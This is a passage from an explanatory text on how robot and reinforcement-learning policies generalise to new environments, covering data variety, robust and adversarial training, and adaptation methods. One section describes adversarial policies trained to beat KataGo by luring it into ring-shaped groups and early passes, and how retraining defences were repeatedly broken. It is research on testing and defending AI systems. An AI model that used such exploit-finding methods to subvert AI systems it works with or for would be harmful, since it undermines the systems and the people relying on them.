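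Extra demonstrations in the same environment soon made little difference. Lin and colleagues therefore advise collecting data in many environments, with a different object in each. Their policies trained on 32 environment-object pairs, with about 50 demonstrations of each, succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects. Four people collected enough data for two tasks in one afternoon.

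The gap between 32 and 10,000 environments probably reflects the tasks. Lin and colleagues' tasks were short, such as pouring water or putting a computer mouse in its place, and the arm makes much the same movement in every room. A new Procgen level can require an entirely different route. Lin and colleagues also started from an image network already trained on a large set of photographs, while the Procgen agents were trained from scratch. The number of environments needed for one task is therefore hard to apply to another.

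### A hundred homes and a lot of other data

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues trained versions of Physical Intelligence's household robot model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places. Every version received the same number of distinct samples, so those trained on more places had more variety but not more data. The robots then had to put dishes in a sink, pack a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed in mock homes. Average performance generally rose with the number of places, and the 104-place version nearly matched one trained in the test homes.

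However, the 104 places are only those where mobile robots recorded data. All of these versions had first trained on recordings from other robots, including fixed arms in a wider range of homes. In the full model's first phase of training, only 2.4% of the examples came from mobile robots doing household tasks. When Black and colleagues left out the other data, the 104-place version did much worse, as did even a version trained in the test homes themselves.

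A second experiment measured what each source of data contributed. The robot had to move named objects into a drawer or sink, including some from categories absent from its training. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), gives the percentages.

| Training data | Familiar categories: chose the right object | Familiar categories: succeeded | Unfamiliar categories: chose the right object | Unfamiliar categories: succeeded |
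|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| Without web images and text | 86 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| Without laboratory data from various robots | 74 | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| Without fixed arms in many homes | 66 | 57 | 33 | 31 |

Removing the fixed arms' recordings cut success with unfamiliar objects from 94% to 31%. Nearly all of that loss came from going to the wrong object. The robot chose correctly only 33% of the time, but usually completed the task when it did. Without the laboratory data, it also failed more often after choosing correctly. The full model did better with unfamiliar categories than with familiar ones, so the two groups were probably not equally hard, and comparing them shows little about how novelty affects success.

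Black and colleagues also took the robot to three real homes and ran each task ten times in each. It performed about as well there as in the mock homes. Some failures were specific to the home, such as an unfamiliar drawer handle or a cabinet that the robot could barely open. Others could have happened anywhere, as when the robot's arm sometimes blocked its view of a spill, or when it opened and closed the same drawer several times.

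The table can't separate the effects of variety and quantity, because removing a source reduces both. Physical Intelligence's next experiment of this kind separated them. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one version of the model of that name without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the one without the most varied tasks did significantly worse on short tasks that nobody had deliberately recorded. This is better evidence for the effect of variety itself than anything in the π0.5 experiments.

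### New tasks and new robots

Most of the tests so far changed the room or the objects. Ai and colleagues also changed the task and the robot. In one test, π0.7 had to fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. None of its folding data came from those arms, and most came from much smaller, lighter ones. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the industrial arms, controlled them remotely and succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. The operators completed slightly more of the task on average (90.9% against 85.6%).

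In the training data, operators of the small arms usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the industrial arms, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits those arms' size and position better. It did best when a second network generated a picture for it of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

Ai and colleagues also tried instructions that contradicted the training data. All the relevant recordings showed rubbish going into the bin and dishes into a tub, and the robot had to do the reverse, so a policy that ignored its instructions would fail. π0.7 followed such instructions much better than the company's earlier models.

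Success rates were often above 90% on tasks from the training data, but fell to between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

It is hard to establish that a task is new to a robot. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer could do only part of the job, but did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used the coaching sessions to train the part of the system that chooses each step, after which the robot could work without a coach. When staff searched the training data, they found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some footage from DROID, a public dataset. They described these as quite different from what the robot did in the test, and concluded that it had combined skills learned elsewhere.

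The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees, based on DROID footage of a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. This is very close to loading a sweet potato, so the model may have recalled a similar example instead of composing a new behaviour.

Ai and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure which tasks are new in a dataset this large, and that the model may mainly be "remixing" what it has learned. They argue that remixing is the essence of this kind of generalisation, and that users benefit either way. This is fair for users whose requests resemble something in the data. But whether the model is remixing matters a great deal for predicting failures, because a model that depends on close examples will do badly where there are none. Retraining the model without any air fryer recordings would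 test this directly. Until someone does that, the shirt-folding result is stronger evidence than the sweet potato result, because it is much easier to check that a particular robot never folded laundry than that no robot ever did anything similar.

### Thirty rented homes

The largest published test in unfamiliar homes came in September 2026. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its humanoid to work in them without any new training. The model, Helix 2.5, succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

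*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), describes the rules of the test. The three chores were putting away 13 to 15 toys, folding towels into a basket and making a bed. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore without a safety intervention by a person. A computer check and human reviewers confirmed that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data for the chores. But Figure had trained the robot on all three chores in other places, so the test was zero-shot only for homes and objects and provides no evidence about chores that the robot has never learned.

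Figure first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, the company's collection of videos of people doing everyday work. *Introducing Index* says that every 1,000 hours of video contain 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments, or about one new environment every nine hours. None of the test chores made up more than 1.90% of this data. Figure also trained a second network with the same design and chore data but without Index, and it succeeded in 9% of trials.

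The difference between 9% and 56% is too large to be due to chance. But the weaker network started from random weights, so the comparison shows only that training on Index was far better than no pre-training. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network trained on images and text. Comparing Index with that kind of start would have shown more clearly what human videos add. The result also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of Index and how much from its size.

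The 56% itself is less certain than 420 trials might suggest. If every trial were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.564 × 0.436 / 420) ≈ 0.024

and the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 61%. But trials in the same home aren't independent. If the bed stands in a tight corner or the light is poor, the robot may fail there again and again. With m trials in each home, and a correlation of ρ between trials in the same home, the variance is larger by a factor of

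1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the trials were split evenly, at 14 per home, a correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same home would widen the interval to about 49% to 64%, and a correlation of 0.3 would widen it to about 46% to 67%. More trials in the same homes would hardly help. With only 30 homes and a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about 10 points either way. These intervals don't apply to homes outside the region, which may have smaller rooms or different beds.

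It is also unclear how many of the 183 failures were due to unfamiliar surroundings. Figure did not have a version of Helix 2.5 trained in the test homes, the control that made the π0.5 result informative. The closest comparison is Helix 02, which was trained on data from the place where it would work. 腾讯科技 reports that Helix 2.5 reached a success rate comparable to Helix 02's with half as much chore data. The similar success rates suggest that the chores are hard even in a familiar home, though the two models also differ in other ways. If the result holds up, a company would not have to fine-tune a robot for each customer to match the older model.

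Figure also reported a scaling law. It trained four models on increasing portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, and their error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly with each doubling. The first three models' results predicted the fourth's error almost exactly. The scaling law is useful for planning data collection, but it covers only prediction error on recorded actions, and a policy with low prediction error can still fail when it controls the robot. Figure therefore cannot use it to estimate how many more hours of video it would need to get from 56% to 90%.

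极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say the model does not really generalise at all. That is hard to reconcile with 237 complete successes with new objects in new homes, unless generalising means doing new chores, which Figure did not test. However, Figure reported these results itself, and no outside group has repeated the test.

### Where variety runs out

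Randomising a simulator protects only against changes that someone thought to include. Suppose training covers every floor from μ = 0.2 upwards, and the cart has learned to brake at 1.2 m. Then a technician fits the range finder that reads 0.2 m too long. The cart now brakes 1 m from the wall, but it needs 1.02 m on the wettest floor, so it hits the wall at about 0.3 m/s. Varying the friction did not help, because the sensor was always accurate in training. Automatic widening would not have helped either, because it widens only the ranges the designers listed. Recordings from real homes have an advantage here, because homes also differ in ways that nobody listed.

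But the real homes used for training are only a sample, and a modest sample will miss unusual features. If 2% of homes have a certain kind of drawer handle, there is a 12% chance that none of 104 randomly chosen homes has it. Combinations of features are much more likely to be missed. If another 2% of homes, independently, have very dim kitchens, only one home in 2,500 has both, and there is a 96% chance that none of the 104 does. A policy may cope with the combination if it has learned to handle each feature separately. π0.7's results suggest that large models can sometimes do this, though with lower success rates.

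Maximising average reward causes a different kind of failure, which more data of the same sort can't fix. Suppose 60% of the training floors are dry and 40% are wet, and the cart can't measure friction. Braking at 0.6 m earns an average reward of 0.55, and braking at 1.2 m earns 0.51. The policy with the highest average therefore brakes at 0.6 m and hits the wall on every wet floor, even after training on thousands of them. Braking at 1.2 m has the higher average only when more than 42% of the training floors are wet. If these crashes are unacceptable, designers can optimise for the worst context instead of the average.

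Cloning can do even worse, because it may blend the recorded behaviours. Suppose half the recordings show experts braking at 0.6 m on dry floors and half show them braking at 1.2 m on wet ones. A network trained on these to minimise squared error, without friction readings, will predict the mean, 0.9 m. The cart then stops too early on the dry floor, earning 0.61, and crashes on the wet one. It averages 0.30, less than it would have earned by always braking at 0.6 m or always at 1.2 m.

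Ai and colleagues had a version of this problem in their own data, which mixes fast and slow work, skilled and clumsy operators, and outright failures. A network trained on such data without labels tends to average the different behaviours. They therefore labelled each training episode with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When using the trained network, the operator asks for fast work of quality 5 without mistakes.

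The labels were tested on laundry folding, using the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and then all of them. Without labels, performance could get worse as poorer recordings were added, but with labels it kept improving even as the average quality of the data fell. More varied data therefore helped when the labels allowed the model to distinguish between different behaviours.

Such labels work because a person can decide in advance what kind of folding to ask for. But a person can't supply a label for a floor's friction if no one has measured it, so a cart that needs a different braking point on each floor has to infer the friction from what happens when it moves.

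## Training for the worst case

A cart that can't measure friction can still avoid crashing if its designers accept lower rewards on easy floors. They choose the environments it must cope with, called the *uncertainty set* U, and look for the policy that does best in its own worst environment:

max over π of min R(π, c), with c in U

This is the *robust* objective. Unlike the average that domain randomisation maximises, it ignores how common each environment is.

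### What caution costs the cart

Let U contain every floor with μ between 0.2 and 0.4. On the wettest floor the cart needs 1.02 m to stop, so the robust policy brakes 1.02 m from the wall. On the dry floor it stops about half a metre short and earns 0.49. Braking later would crash the cart on the wettest floor, and braking earlier would lower its score on the dry one. Because the cart travels 0.2 m between decisions, in practice it brakes 1.2 m from the wall and earns only 0.31 on the dry floor.

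The robust policy brakes at 1.2 m instead of 0.6 m however often the floor is wet, but the effect on average return depends on that frequency. The average hardly falls if 40% of floors are wet, but it drops from 0.86 to 0.34 if only 5% are.

This caution may not be enough on floors outside U. On ice with μ = 0.1 the cart needs 2.04 m to stop, so a cart that brakes at 1.02 m hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. Adding ice to U doesn't help under the present scoring. Braking at 2.04 m would leave the cart 1.53 m short of the wall on the dry floor, for a reward of −0.53, which is lower than the 0 for a crash. The best worst-case reward is then 0, which even a cart that never brakes achieves. A heavier penalty for crashing would make early braking worthwhile again, but the cart would stop about 1.5 m short on every dry floor.

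*Risk-averse* methods compromise between the average and the worst case. A common objective is *conditional value at risk*, the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose again that 5% of floors are wet. With α = 0.05, braking at 0.6 m scores 0 and braking at 1.2 m scores 0.31, so the cart brakes early. With α = 0.5, the scores are 0.82 and 0.31, so the cart brakes late.

### The robust Bellman update

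Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, relates the robust problem to a game between two players. One picks the actions, and the other picks the transition probabilities from the set. An algorithm can solve this game by changing the Q-learning target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ min E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The minimum runs over all the transition probabilities that U allows after action a in state s. Suppose the data give an action a 90% chance of success, worth 1, and a 10% chance of a crash, worth 0. If U allows a crash probability of up to 26%, the action's value is 0.74 instead of 0.9.

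Pessimistic value estimation leaves the estimated value of braking at 0.6 m close to 0.91, because that action is common in the dry-floor records. The robust update lowers this estimate to 0 if the uncertainty set U includes the wet floor.

The update chooses the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. This gives the true worst case only if U allows every combination of those choices, a condition called *rectangularity*. Repeated updates then converge on the robust values, as *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains. For general sets, even convex ones, the problem is strongly NP-hard, according to *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023). A slightly weaker version of rectangularity makes the choices independent across states but not across the actions within a state. *Efficient Algorithms for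 Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that these two versions are essentially the only ones that allow such step-by-step computation without restrictions on the rewards.

Rectangularity can make a policy overcautious because real environments don't change independently at every step. Suppose the cart must climb a ramp, where it loses 1 point if the floor is wet because the wheels slip, and then push a box, where it loses 1 point if the floor is dry because the box drags. If the whole floor is either wet or dry, the cart always loses 1 point. A rectangular set also allows a wet ramp followed by a dry floor, where the cart would lose 2 points. If calling a person to do the job loses 1.5 points, the robust policy will always call someone, although the cart would always lose fewer points by doing the job itself.

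The same independence assumption removes any benefit from experience. If friction at one moment is unrelated to friction at the next, a policy learns nothing useful from a skid and cannot safely become less cautious after measuring the floor. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) proposes a way to relax this assumption.

### An adversary that applies forces

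With a large neural network, designers usually can't compute the worst case exactly. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network to look for it. Their method, RARL, treats a change in the physics as an extra force. For a 10 kg cart braking on a dry floor, a forward push of about 20 N has the same effect as wetting the floor. Training proceeds as follows:

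1. Give the policy and the adversary random starting weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run the policy while the adversary pushes on chosen points, such as a walking robot's feet, and update the policy to raise its return.
3. After a number of updates, hold the policy fixed and train the adversary. Its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for hundreds of rounds.

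Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with the same learning algorithm without an adversary in five simulated tasks, training 50 policies for each task. RARL's policies coped better with changed mass and friction in the tasks where those changes mattered. Without any disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, against 5,093 for ordinary training, and 5,854 on Walker2d, against 5,418. Scores on the other three tasks were almost equal. Robust training therefore need not lower performance in the original environment, perhaps because the adversary also makes practice more varied.

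The limit on the adversary's force determines which changes the training covers. If the adversary can push the 10 kg cart with only 5 N, the policy never trains on anything more slippery than μ = 0.35. If the limit is too high, the policy can't succeed and learns nothing. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that the adversary can learn faster than the policy, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training.

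### Regret instead of return

An adversary that designs whole environments can make the task impossible, for example by walling off the goal of a maze. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, therefore rewarded their adversary for *regret*, which is the best return possible in an environment minus the return the policy actually gets. Their algorithm, PAIRED, estimates the best possible return with a second policy, the antagonist:

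1. A generator network places the walls, the goal and the starting point of a maze.
2. The main policy and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the main policy's average.
4. Training updates the main policy to reduce this number, and the antagonist and generator to increase it.
5. The generator builds another maze.

In an impossible maze both policies score 0, so the generator gets no reward for building it. Similarly, a cart released half a metre from the wall crashes on every floor in U. If U includes this start, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, and the robust objective gives good and bad policies the same score. The regret for this start is 0 for every policy, so a regret objective compares policies on the cases where the cart can stop.

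Regret also favours mazes of suitable difficulty. A policy earns more reward for solving a maze quickly, so the generator gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the main policy doesn't. As the main policy improves, the generator has to make harder mazes.

Dennis and colleagues tested the policies on mazes designed by people, with 50 trials per maze spread over five training runs. On two of these mazes, PAIRED's policies did much better than the others but still failed most of the time. In Labyrinth, they succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for policies trained on the plain worst case and 0% for those trained on random mazes. In Maze, they succeeded in 18% of trials, and the others never succeeded.

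The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how capable the antagonist is. If neither policy solves a hard but possible maze, the estimated regret is 0 and the generator isn't rewarded for building more like it. A policy trained to minimise regret can also still lose performance by being cautious. A cart that can't measure friction still brakes early, because braking at 1.2 m has a regret of 0.60 on the dry floor, while braking at 0.6 m has a regret of 0.82 on the wet one.

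Later work has used the same ideas. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) also deals with adversaries that can choose unrealistically hard conditions, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* applies regret to agents that learn the wrong goal.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Robust training can also work from a fixed set of recordings. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, modified soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities within a distance δ of those in the recorded environment, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With δ = 0.1, a recorded 10% chance of a crash can rise to about 26%, as in the earlier example. The worst expected value over the whole set equals

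max over β ≥ 0 of −β log E[exp(−V(s′)/β)] − βδ

The expectation uses only the recorded environment's probabilities, so the algorithm only has to search over a single number, β, instead of every distribution in the set. A generative network trained on the recordings generates sample next states.

Cui and colleagues trained on data from unmodified simulators and tested under changed conditions. In a spacecraft-landing task with engine power altered by 20%, DR-SAC scored 240 and every other method scored below 180. With power reduced by 30%, it scored 9.8 times as much as SAC, but this ratio is hard to interpret because scores in the task can be negative. In HalfCheetah, with joint damping changed by up to 50%, DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 while SAC fell below 5,950, a difference of about 6%.

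A KL set can only change the probabilities of outcomes that already have nonzero probability under the model. If a model learned on dry floors gives a long skid zero probability, no value of δ will add the wet floor to the set.

A broader comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found smaller benefits from offline robust training. It tested 14 robust algorithms, including domain randomisation, and 6 standard ones under 220 changed conditions. On a scale where a random policy usually scores about 0 and a strong reference policy scores 100, the robust group led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe.

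Part of that lead came from better underlying algorithms. The table compares each kind of robust method with the standard algorithm it builds on, where there was one.

| Kind of robust method | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning objective | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Online, changed training environments | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning objective | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
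| Offline, altered or added data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| Offline, generative model of the dynamics | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

Two of the three offline gains could be zero, and two of the three rest on a single method each. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed data cover too few of the tested changes, and that offline methods are already conservative, which may leave less room for improvement. When several changes occurred together, the strongest online and offline robust methods both scored less than half their normal level.

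The same study shows why designers may want more than a high return. In a simulated drawer-opening task, ordinary domain randomisation and SPiDR, a method that penalises actions whose safety is uncertain, both succeeded 99.6% of the time. But SPiDR stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, while domain randomisation never did. Only SPiDR and RAMU, a risk-averse method, performed both well and safely on both robot tasks in the study.

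Designers also have to choose the right changes to guard against. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π₀.₅ to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur, so making it robust to physical disturbances would have addressed the smaller problem.

### Superhuman Go programs and unusual opponents

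Training against an adversary protects a policy only against the kinds of trouble that adversary finds. Go is a demanding test because the best programs learn by playing against themselves, so they always face an opponent trained to win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. They trained an opponent against a frozen copy of its network, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training.

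Researchers trained an opponent against the Go program KataGo, and it won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. A hand-written rule stopped this completely, so they trained another opponent against the protected version. This one lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The same opponent lost to human amateurs, so its wins over KataGo did not come from general skill at Go.

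KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack almost stopped working, but after Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further, it began winning again. In *Beyond the Board*, Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: the developers' retraining, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. New attacks beat the first two, and the original attack still worked against the third. The table gives the attackers' win rates. KataGo plays better with more search steps per move, and 4,096 are enough for superhuman play.

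| KataGo's defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on ring positions, network of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, network of May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Training on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91% comes from a new attack, described in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more. After the nine rounds, KataGo could resist every attacker it had trained against, but not the next one. KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that two of the later attacks still target ring-shaped groups. Retraining had apparently taught the network to handle particular versions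 of the ring without correcting the underlying weakness.

The rules and the board were the same throughout. The attackers won by steering KataGo into positions that its training had covered poorly, so being superhuman on average did not guarantee that it would play well in the worst case. Retraining made attacks harder, and Wang and colleagues think that much more of it might make them impractical. The win rates can't be used to estimate how often a robot would fail in an ordinary new room, because the attackers were trained specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses, whereas a hazard such as a wet floor isn't chosen to exploit a cart's weaknesses.

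## Working out the new environment from recent experience

A cart with a single braking point for every floor either stops too early on dry floors or crashes on wet ones. It can avoid both by testing the floor first. Suppose the cart can release its brake and a motor can bring it back to 2 m/s. If it brakes for a tenth of a second, well before the wall, it slows by 0.39 m/s on a dry floor and 0.20 m/s on a wet one, which is a deceleration of 3.9 or 2.0 m/s². The cart can calculate the friction from its wheel-speed sensor readings, then brake 0.6 m from the wall on a dry floor or 1.2 m on a wet one. If half the floors are wet, its average return rises from 0.56 to 0.86, the same as if it had been given the friction at the start.

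### A belief about the floor

A single tap may not settle the matter, because sensors are noisy. The cart can instead keep a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible context, and update it with Bayes' rule:

P(c | h) ∝ P(c) P(h | c)

Here c is the context and h is the recent history of actions and observations. Suppose the two floors are equally likely at first and the error in the measured deceleration is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². A reading of 2.5 m/s² is 2.4 times as likely on the wet floor as on the dry one, so the probability of a wet floor rises from 50% to 70%. A second tap with the same reading raises it to 85%.

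Braking at 1.2 m gives the higher expected return whenever the probability of a wet floor is above 42%, so the second reading would not change the decision. Gathering information is worthwhile only if it might change what the cart does. With a perfect sensor, a tap raises the average return by 0.30 if half the floors are wet, but by only 0.04 if 5% are. If brake wear from each tap reduced the return by 0.05, the cart should tap in the first case. In the second, it would do slightly better to brake at 0.6 m without tapping and accept an occasional crash.

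A *Bayes-adaptive* policy makes this trade-off at every step. It chooses each action based on the current state and its belief about the environment, taking into account what the action would reveal. Computing such a policy exactly is feasible only for very simple problems, so practical methods train a network to approximate it.

### Why a visible environment can still be partly unknown

The cart needs memory because its sensors don't measure friction. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that memory can help even when the observation contains everything the policy needs. In one example, an agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture. It loses 1 point for each wrong answer and keeps guessing until it is right. The picture determines the answer, so the best policy on the training pictures is to give the right answer every time. But when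 a policy trained by Q-learning got a new picture wrong, it repeated that answer at every step, because the picture hadn't changed.

Suppose the training data leave a 70% chance that a new picture shows a shirt, 20% a coat and 10% a dress. A policy that always answers "shirt" is wrong for the whole episode 30% of the time, so it loses 6 points on average if episodes last 20 steps. A policy that remembers its wrong answers and moves on to the next most likely one loses 0.4 points on average. The best policy without memory answers at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and loses about 1.6.

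Ghosh and colleagues call the general problem an *epistemic POMDP*. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty caused by a lack of data, and a POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process. Each episode takes place in an environment M drawn from P(M | D), the probability of each environment given the training data D. The policy receives the state but not which environment was drawn. If these probabilities are correct, a policy's average return in this process equals its expected return in the new environment. The best policy generally uses memory, because what happens early in an episode is evidence about M.

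The policy may also take actions that would be wrong in every possible environment if it knew which one it was in. For example, the tap on the brake would waste time if the policy already knew whether the floor was wet or dry.

To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the same 200 Procgen levels, with a penalty for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy acts more randomly where the four disagree. On new levels it outscored a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in Bigfish. Because the combined policy has no memory, these results support allowing for uncertainty but don't measure the benefit of learning during an episode.

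### Estimating physical properties from movement

A walking robot gets evidence about the ground at every step, because a slipping foot changes how its joints move. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used this to help a four-legged robot adapt within a fraction of a second. RMA stands for rapid motor adaptation. Its training takes place entirely in a randomised simulator:

1. The simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the robot's circumstances, including friction, load, the strength of each motor and the height of the ground. A network compresses them into 8 numbers, called the *extrinsics*.
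2. Reinforcement learning trains this network together with a walking policy, which receives the robot's state, its last action and the extrinsics.
3. Another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the extrinsics from the last half second of states and actions. During this training the robot walks using the module's own estimates, so the data include the stumbles that bad estimates cause.
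4. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy chooses joint positions 100 times a second. No weights change.

Kumar and colleagues compared several policies in simulation, over slightly wider ranges of friction, load and motor strength than in training. Conditions could also change during a run.

| Policy | Information about the environment | Success rate |
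|---|---|---|
| Walking policy with the true extrinsics | Exact | 76.2% |
| RMA | The 8 extrinsics, estimated from recent movement | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation | None | 62.4% |
| System identification | The 17 physical values, estimated from recent movement | 56.5% |
| RMA without its adaptation module | None | 52.1% |

RMA scored 11 points higher than domain randomisation and came within 3 points of a policy with perfect information. Estimating the physical values directly worked much less well. Those values are hard to recover because different combinations of friction, load and motor strength can produce the same movement. The policy also needs to know only how they affect walking.

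With plastic over its feet, the physical robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In the run that Kumar and colleagues plotted, the estimated extrinsics changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed after it recovered its gait. The robot also succeeded in 70% of trials on steps along a hiking trail, although its training included no stairs. The samples are small, with only five trials per method in the indoor tests.

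RMA's walking policy receives the true extrinsics throughout its own training, so it isn't rewarded for taking actions to discover them. This does little harm to a walking robot, because its steps provide information about the ground anyway. But rolling gives a cart no information about friction, and a cart policy trained this way would never learn to tap the brake to test it.

### Learning to explore

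A policy can learn to investigate if its training rewards the results. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, did this with a recurrent network, whose internal activations carry information from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its previous action, the reward and a signal that shows whether an episode has just ended. Training repeats four steps:

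1. Draw an environment at random and clear the network's memory.
2. Run several episodes there, keeping the memory from one episode to the next.
3. Update the weights to raise the total reward over all of these episodes.
4. Draw another environment and start again.

This is a form of *meta-learning*, which means training a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience. The weights change slowly during training, and after deployment only the activations change.

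Scoring several episodes together makes a careful first run worthwhile. Suppose the cart can no longer tap its brake and makes ten runs on the same floor, which is equally likely to be wet or dry. Braking at 1.2 m every time earns 5.6 on average. If the cart brakes at 1.2 m on the first run, measures the deceleration and uses the right braking point for the remaining runs, it earns 8.3.

In their largest experiment, Duan and colleagues trained the network to find a target in small 3D mazes, with two episodes in each maze, and tested it on 1,000 new layouts. The average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, so the network was using what it had learned about the maze. In three further episodes the average rose slightly, to between 42 and 44 steps. The network sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched for it again. These figures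 come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

A simpler experiment helped locate the weakness. A *bandit* is a task with one state and several actions, or "arms", each with an unknown average reward. With 50 arms and 500 attempts, RL² earned a total reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index, a specialised method for such problems. When Duan and colleagues instead trained the same network to copy the Gittins method's choices, it matched that method's performance. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

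The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes RL² in the line of research that led to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA). In 2023, AdA applied the same principle on a much larger scale, to tasks in a simulated 3D world.

### Starting weights that adapt quickly

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, took a different approach, known as MAML. The network needs no memory, because adaptation changes its weights. Training looks for starting weights θ from which a small update gives good results on any of the training tasks. The inner update adapts the weights to task i:

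θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on that task (in reinforcement learning, the return with its sign reversed) and α is a step size. The outer update then improves the starting weights according to how well the *adapted* weights do on fresh data:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Let θ be just the cart's braking distance, and let the loss be its squared distance from the target, which is 0.6 m on a dry floor and 1.2 m on a wet one. From θ = 0.9 with α = 0.4, one inner update gives 0.66 m on the dry floor and 1.14 m on the wet one, and both stop the cart in time. The starting value can itself be a bad policy, as 0.9 m would cause a crash on the wet floor. In this example, ordinary training on both floors would also find 0.9 m. But a large network has many possible starting points with similar average performance, and MAML selects one that responds well to an update.

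Finn and colleagues tested MAML on two simulated robots, a "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", which had to run at a new target speed or in a given direction. The robots performed well after two or three updates. Ordinary training on all the tasks, followed by fine-tuning, took much longer to adapt and in some cases did worse than starting from random weights. But each MAML update used 20 or 40 episodes of experience, whereas RMA adapts in half a second. MAML is therefore more useful for a robot that can practise before starting work than for one that must adapt immediately, such as after stepping on oil.

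These tests also put ordinary training at a disadvantage, because the robot's observations didn't show whether it should run forwards or backwards. A policy trained on both would get conflicting training signals. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) later found that multi-task training followed by fine-tuning was competitive with meta-learning. MAML's extra complexity is therefore hard to justify without a comparison against plain fine-tuning on the same tasks with the same amount of new experience.

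### Transformers that learn from their context

A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, can take a long record of past events as input, called its *context*. Researchers have trained transformers to adapt using this record alone by having them predict actions, which avoids the difficult reinforcement learning step in RL².

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained on the histories of other learning algorithms:

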